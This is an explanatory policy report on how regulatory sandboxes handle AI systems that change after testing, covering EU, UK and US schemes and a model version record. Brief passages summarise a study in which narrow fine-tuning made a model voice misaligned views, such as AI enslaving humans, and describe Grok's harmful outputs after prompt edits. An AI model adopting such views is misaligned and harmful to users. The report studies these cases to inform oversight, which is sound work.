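# Regulatory sandbox exit criteria for AI systems that are updated after approval

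## What a sandbox approves and how an AI system changes afterwards

A regulatory sandbox is a scheme in which a firm tests a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, sometimes with some of the usual rules relaxed. Exit is when the test ends and the regulator and the firm settle what happens to the product next. Exit criteria are the conditions a product must meet to leave the sandbox and the terms that apply to it afterwards. Those later terms are especially important for an AI system, because firms keep changing the system after the test, but the results apply only to the version that was tested.

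The name comes from computing, where a sandbox is an isolated area in which a program can run without harming the rest of the machine. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, applied the idea to regulation. It proposed its scheme in November 2015 and opened it to applicants in June 2016, according to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*. Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a research note for the European Parliament, reports that sandboxes have since appeared in transport, energy, telecommunications and health. *Article 57* of the EU AI Act now requires every member state to set up or join at least one AI sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline.

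AI featured in 37% of applications to the FCA's innovation services in 2026, up from 31% in 2025 (FCA, *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services*, 2026). In November 2026 the MHRA, the UK's medicines and devices regulator, announced a sandbox for digital mental health products (MHRA, *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*, 2026). On 4 December, EU governments agreed on common principles for all kinds of sandboxes (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The European Commission had proposed the principles in September as a recommendation, which is non-binding, as Divissenko notes in *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026).

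### Entry, testing and exit

*Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* sets out the FCA's procedure. A firm applies with a testing plan and has to show that its product is innovative and will benefit consumers. Staff aim to finish a first check in two to three weeks, and a panel of senior decision makers then takes eight to twelve weeks over the full assessment. If the firm needs authorisation for the activity, it receives a restricted one, which lets it test the product only in the way it has agreed with the FCA. Testing normally lasts about six months. The firm then has three months to submit a final report, and must apply separately to have any restrictions on its authorisation lifted.

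According to the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox* page, tests typically run on a small scale and with a limited number of consumers. The evidence at exit therefore covers one system, used by a fairly small group of people over a few months.

The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025), a guide for regulators from the intergovernmental policy organisation, defines a successful test as one that ran as planned. Even after a successful test, the regulator still has to decide whether the firm may sell the product. It can prohibit the product, approve it under the existing licensing rules, or approve it on condition that the firm alters the product or the authorities alter the rules. The OECD also names six things that a sandbox agreement should settle before testing starts: the time period, responsibilities, data collection, performance indicators, the frequency of meetings, and an exit plan to prevent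 disruption when the test stops. None of the six covers the firm's later updates to the product.

A market authorisation permits a product to go on sale or a firm to carry on a line of business, which a sandbox test cannot do. A no-action letter is weaker. In it, a regulator states that it does not intend to act against a firm over a described product while stated conditions hold, but the law does not change. Some sandboxes offer similar assurance during the test. The UK's data protection regulator has used letters signalling that participants who act in good faith will not face immediate penalties, according to *Learning from Practice* (2025), a comparison of existing schemes by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank. "Approval" here means any official decision or assurance on which a firm relies after testing, whether a licence, a letter or a favourable exit report,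 though their legal effects differ considerably.

Any approval rests on a description of a product, and its value to the firm depends on how long that description stays accurate. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership argues that firms need confidence that a sandbox's conclusions will "remain valid unless there are material changes or unforeseen harms". That is reasonable, but it leaves open which changes are material, and many changes to an AI system could be.

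### The parts that can change

A deployed AI system usually has several parts besides the model, and different people can change each of them, sometimes people outside the firm that holds the approval.

| Part | Who can change it | How visible the change is |
|---|---|---|
| Weights: the numbers, learned in training, that determine the model's outputs | The firm, if it trains or hosts the model; otherwise the supplier | Clear to whoever hosts the model; outsiders see only different outputs |
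| System prompt: standing instructions that the model receives before the user's input | The firm's product staff | A text edit, easy to record and easy to make without a record; users rarely see it |
| Retrieved documents: texts the system looks up before answering | The firm's content staff, or outside publishers | Often changes daily with no software release |
| Tools and permissions: other software the system can operate, and what it may do there | The firm, a business customer's administrators, the tool's owner | A new permission shows in the settings; a change inside someone else's tool may not |
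| Safeguards: filters, spending limits, points where a person must review | The firm; the supplier, for filters built into its service | Weakening one may leave average performance untouched, since safeguards act in rare cases |
| Decision thresholds: the score at which the system accepts, refuses or refers a case | The firm or a business customer | One number, simple to log; shows up in acceptance rates |
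| Foundation model: a general-purpose model on which many products are built | Usually another company | Depends on the supplier's notice and version names |

The tested version is the exact combination of these things on which the firm and the regulator gathered their evidence. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, would also include data pipelines, user interfaces and the procedures people use to oversee the system, because a redesigned screen can change how a doctor reads an output even when the output is the same.

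The size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a hospital uses a model that scores scans for signs of disease, and it lowers the score at which a scan goes to a specialist from 0.5 to 0.3. The model still gives each scan the same score, but the specialist's workload changes, as do the numbers of missed cases and false alarms. By contrast, a large retraining run may barely change the results on the approved task.

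A regulator also cannot test the parts one by one and add up the results. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 262 papers relevant to testing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps with tools and memory. It argues that failures often come from the way the planner, memory, tools and users work together. Adding a tool can therefore change behaviour that earlier tests established, even if the model stays the same. Of the 262 papers, 105 dealt with behaviour and only 14 with whether a system's validity lasts. These counts don't measure the quality of the research, but they suggest that a regulator drafting exit terms has little of it to draw on.

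Changes to an AI system can be hard to see even when nobody hides them. Ferrario and Hatherley use "update opacity" to describe cases where expert users cannot tell why the current version gives a different output from its predecessor on the same input. There may be no record of the update, or the record may sit in another department's technical files or reach a clinician who is too busy with acute care to read it. A regulator has less direct contact with the system than any of these users and knows mainly what the firm reports.

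### Change and drift

A system can also get worse when nobody has modified it. Drift is a change in a system's performance over time caused by changes in its inputs, users or surroundings. A fraud detector with the same weights and threshold will miss more fraud once criminals adopt a new method.

Change control is the procedure by which a firm describes, assesses, tests, authorises and records a change, and reverses it if necessary. It cannot catch drift, which happens without anyone proposing or releasing a change, so someone has to measure the system in use. Drift may first occur on the day of exit, when a product that a limited group of consumers tried under supervision is released to everyone else.

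The field uses "drift" loosely. Mirto and colleagues, for example, write of behaviour drifting with updates and with a system's stored memory. The narrow meaning is more useful for exit terms because it separates changes a firm can announce beforehand from those it can only detect. Some cases are still hard to classify. An assistant that keeps notes from past conversations alters its own stored data through ordinary use, and one that searches the live web takes in documents that nobody at the firm has chosen. Part of the system has changed in both cases, so "drift" is the wrong word, yet nobody would think to file a change request. Exit terms for such products have to limit what the system may store or search, or require regular tests of what it has accumulated.

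### Evidence from version 1, reliance on version 4

In a hypothetical case, a lender tests an assistant that answers borrowers who have fallen behind on their payments. Version 1 does well over six months, and the exit report records a low rate of wrong answers. Version 2 uses a rewritten set of policy documents. Version 3 gains a tool for rescheduling payments, whereas version 1 could only explain the options. Version 4 runs on a newer foundation model from the same supplier. Each change seemed modest to the team that made it. A year later, a borrower complains about a rescheduled loan, and the lender presents the exit report in response. The report is accurate about version 1, but it doesn't cover rescheduling, which version 1 could not do.

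Any one of those steps could have invalidated part of the evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists model updates, retraining, data refreshes, new tools and changes to the software around the model as events that can each invalidate a safety argument built on fixed evidence. But *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) separates the apparatus of a test from its results: task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow can often be reused, whereas claims about outputs need new evidence once the system has changed materially. The lender could therefore reuse its original test questions on version 4, but it would have to measure the error rate again.

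*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, links each claim to its supporting evidence and each piece of evidence to the parts of the system it depends on. In its worked example, an imaginary agent that handles refunds, a major model update invalidates one piece of evidence. The claim resting on that evidence goes back to "unresolved", and whoever authorised the agent must review the decision. Evidence that did not depend on the model stands. Because the agent is imaginary, the example does not show that a firm could keep such records accurately for a large product.

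Version 4 may well be better than version 1, but the lender does not yet have the evidence to claim that it is.

### What a loose rule costs, and a strict one

Under a loose rule, a firm can sell an untested system on the strength of an old test result. Customers and investors may think the approval covers the version now on sale, and a firm that pays to test again gains little over a rival that does not. Users are also at risk, because they have learned when to trust the system and when to check it. Ferrario and Hatherley stress that this knowledge can become outdated without anyone noticing when the system changes.

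A strict rule can also harm people, because a faulty version stays in service while its repair awaits approval. If every update had to wait as long as an application to the FCA's sandbox, a repair would take ten to fifteen weeks to reach users. That figure is for admission, not for any existing review of updates, but it illustrates how slow a panel decision is compared with a software fix. Ferrario and Hatherley argue that halting updates altogether wouldn't solve the problem, because a fixed system becomes less suited to its environment as that environment changes. Firms may also respond to a slow procedure by combining small corrections into one large release, which is harder to test, or by leaving the scheme, as the US lending company Upstart did when it gave up its no-action letter in 2022.

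### Five basic answers

Regulators have five basic ways of dealing with the problem.

- Freeze the version: the approval covers the tested version alone, and the firm may not alter it.
- Require notice: the firm may change the system but must tell the regulator, either beforehand or soon afterwards.
- Require prior approval: the firm must wait for the regulator's consent before it releases a change of a specified kind.
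- Agree changes in advance: along with the product, the regulator authorises a list of future changes and the tests each one must pass.
- Monitor and let the approval expire: the firm measures the system in use, and the approval lapses at a set time unless fresh evidence renews it.

Freezing, notice, prior approval and advance agreement apply only to changes that somebody decides to make. A frozen fraud detector still drifts, and a firm that rents its foundation model may be unable to promise a freeze. Monitoring with an expiry date does address drift. *R-BED* applies the same logic when it forbids an authorisation to run past the final expiry date of any evidence it depends on. But monitoring finds problems only after the system has begun to affect people. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* argues that, for a high-stakes system, learning about safety in this way "simply relocates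 the cost of uncertainty". Exit terms for a system that both changes and drifts therefore need some control before release and some measurement after it. Most of the difficulty is in deciding which changes should get which treatment.

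## What current AI sandboxes decide at exit

At exit, most AI sandboxes give the firm a document about the test and leave later changes to the ordinary law of the sector. How useful the document remains after an update depends on what it records, what legal effect it has, whether it identifies the tested version, and whether the scheme has any terms on later changes. The EU has the most detailed written rules on these points, although its member states have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes.

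### The exit documents in the EU AI Act

Under Article 57 of the EU AI Act, the authority supervising a sandbox must give a firm that leaves it an exit report setting out the activities, their results and the lessons learned. If the firm asks, the authority must also provide written proof of the activities the firm carried out successfully.

Neither document allows a company to sell a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants. The company must first complete a conformity assessment, which shows whether the system meets the Act's requirements. It can assess some systems itself, but for others it needs a notified body, an independent organisation that a government has designated for the task. Market surveillance authorities then police the products on sale. Article 57 lets the company present its sandbox documents to notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, which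 must take them "positively into account" to speed up the assessment "to a reasonable extent". The article does not define a reasonable extent, so a notified body might skip a test that the sandbox had already run, or it might read the report and run the test anyway.

The system may have changed by the time of that assessment. Article 57 does not require either document to identify a version, and it has no procedure for telling the assessor what the company has changed since the test. The Act's rules on technical documentation, however, require the company to state the system's version. An assessor with both the sandbox and technical documents could therefore compare the assessed version with the tested one, but only if someone in the sandbox recorded which version was tested.

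The authority's power to suspend covers only the sandbox. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and no effective mitigation is possible, the authority can halt the testing or the firm's participation, temporarily or permanently. It must then inform the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the Act. An authority has to use its ordinary enforcement powers to stop a harmful update once the product is on sale.

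Article 57 also protects participants from administrative fines under the Act, provided they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The plan sets out the objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods that the firm and the authority have agreed for the test. Participants remain liable for damage to third parties. The article sets no end date for the protection, so a firm might try to rely on it after exit. The firm's claim would be weak if the harm came from a change that neither the plan nor the guidance had covered.

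The 2026 amendments also allow the AI Office to run an EU-level sandbox. The systems it would serve include those that developers build on their own general-purpose models. These developers control both the product and the underlying model, so they could promise exact notice of model updates, which a firm using another company's model often cannot do.

### The Commission's draft rules

Article 58 requires the Commission to set out the detailed arrangements in an implementing regulation, a binding set of rules made under the Act. Under the European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), leaving a sandbox is not permission to put the system on the market and gives no presumption of conformity.

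Under a presumption of conformity, authorities assume that a system that follows an officially published European standard meets the corresponding requirements. Few AI firms can use this presumption yet. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one such standard for the Act, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated 2026). While standards are scarce, an exit report may be one of the few official documents a firm can show an assessor, and it could matter more in practice than its legal status suggests.

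Under Article 6 of the draft, the written proof must contain at least these elements:

- the types of development, training, validation or testing that the firm successfully carried out, and the sector concerned;
- the legal requirements that the authority evaluated;
- whether the firm completed the project.

The exit report adds the main regulatory issues and how the participants resolved them, any serious incidents, and lessons for similar cases. The authority must deliver it within two months after participation ends.

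Neither list includes a version, a configuration or a performance figure. The Act requires the exit report to include results, so it should contain some measurements. Under the draft, an authority can add a version identifier but does not have to, and two authorities could reasonably produce very different reports on the same product.

The draft also gives the two documents different purposes. The written proof is meant to inform notified bodies and market surveillance authorities, while the exit report serves "regulatory learning purposes". This is hard to reconcile with Article 57, which lets firms use both as evidence of compliance. If authorities follow the draft's division closely, assessors will rely mainly on the written proof, which is shorter and contains less about the test.

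If the lender with the repayment assistant had gone through an EU sandbox, a written proof with only the minimum contents would confirm that the lender tested an assistant, list the relevant requirements and record that the project was complete. The proof would be the same whether the lender was now selling version 1, which explained repayment options, or version 4, which reschedules loans and runs on a different foundation model.

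Authorities may hold better records than the ones they give out. Article 4 of the draft requires them to record activities and "updates related to participation", and to keep records on the systems that firms develop or test. If a market surveillance authority later investigates, the sandbox authority must give it further information on request. An investigator might be able to reconstruct the tested version from these records, if they are detailed enough. Customers have access to less information, because the authority publishes the exit report only with the participant's agreement, though it may release non-confidential key findings without it.

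### After exit, and back in again

The draft has one short article on what happens after participation. Besides answering requests from market surveillance authorities, a sandbox authority may run voluntary follow-up with former participants. The follow-up must help assess whether participation was effective, gather information that could encourage innovation and uptake, and supply material for the authority's annual report. The article does not require former participants to report a new model, an extra tool or a fall in accuracy.

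Other parts of the AI Act do impose duties after sale, chiefly through the rules on post-market monitoring and on substantial modification (a change serious enough to require a fresh assessment). These duties arise because a system is high-risk, and they are the same whether or not the firm went through a sandbox.

A firm may also find it hard to return for advice about an update. Under the draft, a system already on the market can enter the sandbox only if it "will be subject to substantial modification". If none of the lender's updates met that test alone, the lender could not bring any of them back to the sandbox, even though together they had produced a different product. A firm that does apply has to accept that its change is substantial and probably requires a new conformity assessment. This gives firms a reason not to apply when they are unsure whether a change is substantial, which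 is when they have most to gain from a regulator's advice.

During the test, a regulator can use the sandbox plan to set terms on which version of the system the firm may use. The plan must describe the system, the scope of the activities, the legal requirements under examination and an end date, and the two sides can amend it by agreement. Breach of the plan's conditions and parameters can lead to suspension. A regulator could therefore name the model, system prompt and tools as parameters, so that a firm that replaced the model during the test without agreement would be in breach. That sanction ends when the firm leaves the sandbox, and to bind the firm afterwards the regulator needs a power from another law or a voluntary commitment from the firm.

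The draft regulation could still change. The Commission took comments until 13 January 2026, according to its notice *Regulatory Sandboxes*, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, submitted formal comments on 6 March (EDPS 2026). The latest firm evidence on the regulation's status is from 1 April, when Marcelin reported that the Commission had not yet adopted any implementing act. A firm negotiating exit terms should look for an adopted text before relying on any article of the draft.

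### How the Omnibus moved the deadline

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gave member states their extra year. It came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The Commission proposed the law in November 2025, and Parliament passed it on 16 June 2026, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Council of the European Union's record of the vote, *Abstimmungsergebnis* (2026), dates the final adoption to 29 June.

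The Omnibus also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. A firm that left a sandbox on the new deadline for opening sandboxes could wait four months, or a full year, before the high-risk rules applied to it. If it updated its product monthly, the product would go through about four versions in the first case and twelve in the second. If the exit report didn't identify the version tested, an assessor would then have trouble deciding which findings still held.

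Some products may not have access to these sandboxes. For certain sectors with their own safety laws, including aviation and motor vehicles, the Omnibus applies the sandbox articles only where those laws have incorporated the AI Act's high-risk requirements. Makers of such products need to consult their own sector's law for terms on software changes.

In December 2026, EU governments agreed on common principles for sandboxes. The principles include minimum elements for a shared framework and a request that governments keep the administrative burden low, The Brussels Times reported. Because they are a recommendation, they cannot oblige a firm to report an update.

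### Early practice in Germany and Spain

Germany tested the sandbox procedure before it had to. The Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, ran a pilot with the federal data protection commissioner and the digital ministry of the state of Hesse. The final report, published by the Hessisches Ministerium für Digitalisierung und Innovation (2026), describes the pilot as a test of the conditions for putting AI sandboxes into practice. Its appendices discuss the Commission's draft and the German bill to implement the Act. The pilot provides evidence about how authorities can organise a sandbox, but it cannot show whether an exit report remains valid after a product changes, because there were no settled rules for leaving the sandbox.

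The Bundesnetzagentur describes the sandbox as a place to examine new and complex legal questions from businesses before their systems reach the market. The answers to such questions can still apply after a system is updated. If the authority concludes that a system is high-risk because it ranks job applicants, that conclusion still holds after retraining because the system still ranks applicants, whereas an error rate measured before retraining may no longer be accurate. If an exit report separated legal findings from test results and stated the facts each depended on, a firm could rely on the legal findings for longer.

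Spain opened its sandbox well before the EU deadline. The experience led the country's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, to publish guidelines in December 2025, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Such guidance helps many firms, including those that never took part, but it cannot replace terms for one firm's product because it cannot specify which of that firm's tools or data sources the authority examined.

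Marcelin warns that national authorities may have unequal resources and that companies may choose the less stringent sandboxes. The Commission's draft aims for mutual recognition of results across the EU, which strengthens that incentive because a firm could present a superficial report from a lenient authority to an assessor in another member state. A mandatory description of the tested version would at least show that assessor how much the first authority had examined.

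### Three British regulators

The MHRA's AI Airlock, launched in 2024, brings manufacturers of AI medical devices together with regulators and health service experts to work on particular regulatory problems. Participating devices still need conformity marking before sale. The scheme mainly produces published findings, which can inform a manufacturer's later application and the MHRA's own guidance.

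Two products in the pilot raised the problem of change. Newton's Tree, a British company, brought a service that monitors AI tools in hospitals for drift. AutoMedica brought an assistant that uses a language model to answer clinicians' questions from published medical guidelines. When the guideline body revises its advice, the assistant's answers should change too, so the product in clinical use can change even if the manufacturer freezes the model. A second phase of the Airlock followed in 2025. For changes after approval, the manufacturer has to rely on medical device law, where the MHRA supports plans that authorise specified changes in advance.

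In the FCA's sandbox, the firm itself submits the main exit report. If the activity needs authorisation, that authorisation has legal force, but it applies to the firm and its line of business. A lender with permission to lend can replace its credit model and keep the same permission. When the FCA lifts the test restrictions, it removes the only part of the authorisation that described the tested product.

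Under the FCA's Principles for Businesses, a firm still has a general duty to tell the regulator anything the regulator would reasonably expect to be told. A model change that caused serious harm to customers would plainly qualify. The firm makes the first judgement about whether a routine move to a newer foundation model also qualifies.

In 2025 the FCA added AI Live Testing for firms that are ready to use an AI system with real customers. The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA and a technical partner help these firms work out how to assess a system in use, including its governance, risk controls and monitoring. The programme does not license models, so a firm leaves with better methods but no certificate. This may suit a system that changes often, because a sound testing procedure remains useful for the next version, whereas a certificate for the current one would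 soon be out of date. However, outsiders such as customers cannot tell from a firm's participation whether it still applies the methods it learned.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, has published exit reports from its sandbox. They describe what the firm wanted to do, which questions of data protection law arose, and how the firm and the ICO dealt with them. One covers Onfido, an identity-checking company that worked on measuring and reducing bias in its facial recognition. The ICO has also offered participants a statement of regulatory comfort at exit. In it, the ICO states that it saw no sign, based on the information the firm supplied during the sandbox, that the product would break data protection law.

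Because the ICO's statement refers to the information supplied, it is conditional on that description, much like a no-action letter. If Onfido later trained its system on a new source of photographs, the statement would not cover the new data. But this condition does not specify when the firm should return to the ICO. The firm has to notice for itself that the facts no longer match the description, and the ICO may learn of the difference only after a complaint.

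### State sandboxes in the United States

American schemes emphasize relief from existing law more than a final report. In 2024, Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and allowed it to sign regulatory mitigation agreements, under which the state can reduce fines or give a firm time to correct a violation before penalties apply. Each agreement must limit the use of the technology, such as by number of users or area, and state the safeguards the firm will apply. The original law limited relief to twelve months, with one possible extension. When the relief ends, the ordinary rules apply again, so the important exit decision for the firm is whether the state changes those rules.

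In January 2026 Utah announced an agreement with Doctronic, a health company whose AI system renews certain prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. At launch, doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the system could issue more without that check. This condition is unusually concrete and easy to understand, but it doesn't depend on which model wrote the prescriptions. If the company replaced the model after the 250th renewal, the doctors would have reviewed only the old model's work. An agreement of this type needs to require notice of model changes and specify whether they restart the count.

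Texas set up its sandbox in the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources can let a firm test an AI system for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, without some of the licences or authorisations it would otherwise need. The attorney general cannot bring an action over a law that the state has waived for the test. Every quarter, the participant must report performance metrics, explain how the system is reducing risks, and pass on feedback from consumers and others affected.

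Quarterly reports could reveal that a system is getting worse, even when nobody has altered it, and few other sandbox rules provide for that. They are a poor way to control releases, because a firm could introduce a new model the day after one report and not describe its effects until almost three months later. The reporting duty also ends when the product leaves the sandbox and enters general use.

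The SANDBOX Act, a bill that Senator Ted Cruz introduced in September 2025, would create a longer federal sandbox in which AI companies could apply for waivers or modifications of federal regulations. Each waiver would last two years, and renewals could extend it to ten. Over ten years, a company would probably replace every part of the system described in its application. Each renewal would give the agency a chance to ask for a description of the current version and new evidence about it, but two years is a long time to wait for either.

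### The schemes compared

In the table, "none" means that the scheme itself has no general term on the point. Other law may still apply, and an individual agreement may add a term.

| Scheme | What the firm leaves with | Legal effect | Is a version identifier required? | Terms on changes after exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and the December 2025 draft | Exit report; written proof on request | Assessors must take both into account; no approval or presumption of conformity | None | None; voluntary follow-up only |
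| MHRA AI Airlock | Findings from the project | No marketing approval | None | None; medical device law applies |
| FCA sandbox | The firm's own final report; where needed, a decision on lifting restrictions | Authorisation lets the firm carry on the activity | None after the restrictions end | None specific to models; general duty to notify |
| FCA AI Live Testing | Advice on assessing and monitoring the system | No licence for the model | None | None specific to models; general duty to notify |
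| ICO sandbox | Exit report; possibly a statement of regulatory comfort | Comfort limited to the information supplied | None; the description of the product sets the limits | None; the comfort does not cover materially different facts |
| Utah | No standard certificate; relief ends with the agreement | Temporary relief on stated conditions | Left to each agreement | None after the agreement ends |
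| Texas | No standard certificate; relief ends with the test period | Temporary waiver of some requirements | None | None; quarterly reports stop at exit |

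## Recording exactly what was tested

A version record lists everything that affected a test's results, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the system now in use is the one that was tested. Without it, nobody can judge a later update, because they don't know what the system was like before the change. Few sandboxes ask for a version record, but a regulator can require one in the testing plan.

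A firm often adjusts its product during a sandbox test. If it pools results from several versions, the combined results do not describe any single version. The firm should therefore freeze the system for the final measurement or report each version separately. It should also export the record from the running system, because design documents may describe settings that have since changed.

### The triage assistant and its record

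In a hypothetical hospital emergency department, a nurse enters a patient's symptoms and vital signs into an AI assistant. The assistant looks up the relevant guidelines, reads the patient's medical record and gives the case an urgency score from 0 to 100. If the score is 60 or more, it alerts the duty doctor. The firm that sells the assistant wrote its prompt, assembled the guideline library and built one tool for reading records and another for sending alerts. The model runs on another company's servers.

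In the sandbox, the assistant escalated 940 of 1,000 cases that a panel of doctors had judged urgent (94%). It also escalated 300 of 2,000 non-urgent cases (15%). The record should include both figures, since an assistant that escalated every case would score 100% on the first.

Several entries in the record below include a hash, a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the code, so anyone with the file can check that it is the original. A hash cannot show what changed or whether the change matters, so the firm also has to keep the files.

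| Field | Entry for the triage assistant | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model identifier and hash | Supplier's ID for a fixed release; hosting platform and region; test dates; no hash, because the supplier keeps the weights | Nobody can tell whether a later model is the tested one |
| Prompt text | Full text of prompt 12, with its hash | A product team can rewrite the instructions and leave no trace |
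| Sampling settings | Temperature 0; high reasoning effort; one run per case | The firm can switch to a cheaper setting under the old result |
| Retrieval sources | 212 guidelines as they stood on the first test day, each with a hash; the search returns five passages | Advice changes with no software release |
| Tools and permissions | Record reader: view only. Alert tool: can send alerts, cannot cancel them | The assistant can gain powers that nobody tested |
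| Safeguards | Supplier's content filter as of the test dates; after a refusal or a 20-second silence, the nurse decides unaided | A stricter filter looks like a worse model, or a looser one like a better model |
| Threshold | Escalate at 60 or above | A change in workload and missed cases has no visible cause |
| Intended users | Trained triage nurses, for adult patients in emergency departments | The hospital can offer the assistant to people whose use nobody tested |
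| Test data | 3,000 past cases from two hospitals; three doctors judged urgency; hash of the full set; developers had no access | A later test on easier cases looks like an improvement |
| Results by subgroup | Urgent cases escalated: 68 of 80 with an interpreter, 872 of 920 without; 351 of 380 aged 65 or over, 589 of 620 younger | Harm to a small group disappears in the average |

Some of this record is commercially sensitive, so the firm can give the full version to the regulator in confidence and publish only a version number, the intended use and the main results. It can also keep the test cases secret and lodge a hash of them, so that it can later prove it has not changed them.

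### The model and its settings

A firm that holds its model's weights can record a hash of them, but a firm that rents a model depends on the supplier's name for it, and some names can later refer to a different version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, the weights and configuration behind each Claude model ID are fixed, and any update is released under a new ID. Some older Claude models also have aliases, which point to the newest dated release. The two kinds of name can look alike: "claude-sonnet-4-6" is a fixed ID, while "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias. The record therefore has to state whether the name it contains is a fixed ID or an alias.

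Even with a fixed model ID, Anthropic can change the safety classifiers, sampling logic and request-routing software around the model, and it warns that such updates occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. The triage record therefore includes the platform and the test dates.

Changing a model's weights for one purpose can affect its behavior in unrelated areas. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked it selected questions unrelated to code. The retrained model gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The training data was deliberately bad, so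 ordinary retraining is unlikely to do as much damage. Still, a firm that repeated only its coding tests after this training would have missed the problem.

Sampling settings control how a model produces its answer. The best known is temperature, which sets how random the choice of each word is. A temperature of zero should give the same answer every time, but *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Ong, Ning et al., 2025) notes that outputs vary even then. The firm should therefore record how many times it ran each case and how it combined the answers.

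Many newer models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason before answering. Claude Fable 5.1 defaults to high effort in Anthropic's coding tool and to medium in its chat app, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. The default depends on the product, so "default settings" is not an adequate entry.

### Prompts, documents and tools

Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025, *Communications Medicine*) wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one invented detail, such as a laboratory test that does not exist, and gave them to six language models. On average, the models accepted or elaborated on the invented detail in 66% of answers. A prompt designed to discourage this reduced the average to 44%, and GPT-4o's rate from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference. If a firm had tested GPT-4o with that prompt and later deleted the warning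 to save space, the error rate could have more than doubled even though the model had not changed.

Prompt changes have also caused public failures. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI blamed an unauthorised edit to the prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts, which lets outsiders compare versions. In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages after another change to its instructions. xAI tested the bot with parts of the instructions removed and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI said the underlying model was not the cause.

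Retrieved documents work much like an extension of the prompt. Ong and colleagues argue, without measuring it themselves, that further training or a new retrieval system may look like a low-risk revision of a medical product yet significantly change its risks. The record has to include the search settings as well as the documents, because a search that returns three passages instead of five may omit an important one.

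The effect of tools is easier to measure. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many subjects, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 scored 56.6% without tools and 63.6% with them. Its score with tools was higher than the 60.9% that the more expensive Fable 5.1 scored without them. An exam score is evidence that tools change what a system can do, but it doesn't measure the damage the system could cause with them, which depends on its permissions. If the triage firm let its alert tool cancel alerts, the assistant could undo a correct escalation, which the tested version could not do.

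The record should also state whether the software forces the model to use a tool or lets it choose. Fable 5 accepted forced tool use, but the same instruction returns an error in its successor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*. A triage product that relied on forcing the model to send an alert would need a redesign before it could move to the new version.

### Safeguards

Two products can share the same weights and still behave differently. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model". Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is open to all customers, whereas organisations have to apply for Mythos. A record that gave only a hash of the weights could not distinguish them.

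The difference shows up in some test results. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Anthropic ran Fable with its safeguards on, and when they flagged a cybersecurity task, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed it instead. Fable's score therefore partly reflects the older model's work. On a scientific test, the gap between the 5.2 versions is much smaller, 74.6% against 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, possibly because fewer of the tasks trigger the safeguards.

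When Fable 5 launched, its biology safeguards sent almost all biology queries to a less capable model. Medical questions often triggered these safeguards too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company retrained the classifier that detects such queries in August 2026, and that these diversions fell by about 85% in its tests. The change affected questions about symptoms, laboratory results and clinical tasks. A triage assistant built on Fable 5 could therefore have received a different mix of answers in September than in July, under the same model name. Anthropic announced this change, but a supplier may also make one without notice.

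It also matters what the product does after a refusal. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, when Fable 5 declines a request from a customer's software, the reply technically counts as a success. Software that checks only for error codes could therefore file the refusal as a completed case. Suppose the supplier's filter refused 6 of the 1,000 urgent cases in the triage test, and the firm counted them among its 60 misses. The other 54 misses then came from the model's scoring. The firm needs that breakdown to know which part to repair.

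### Test data, users and subgroups

A score is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025), which reports work done at the US Food and Drug Administration, cites an experiment in which subtle changes to a coding test cut scores by an average of 39.4% across 51 models. Garcia and colleagues suspect that developers had fitted their models too closely to the original questions. The questions may also have been in a model's training data. The triage record should therefore give the date any test case became public, so that a reviewer can compare it with the model's training cutoff.

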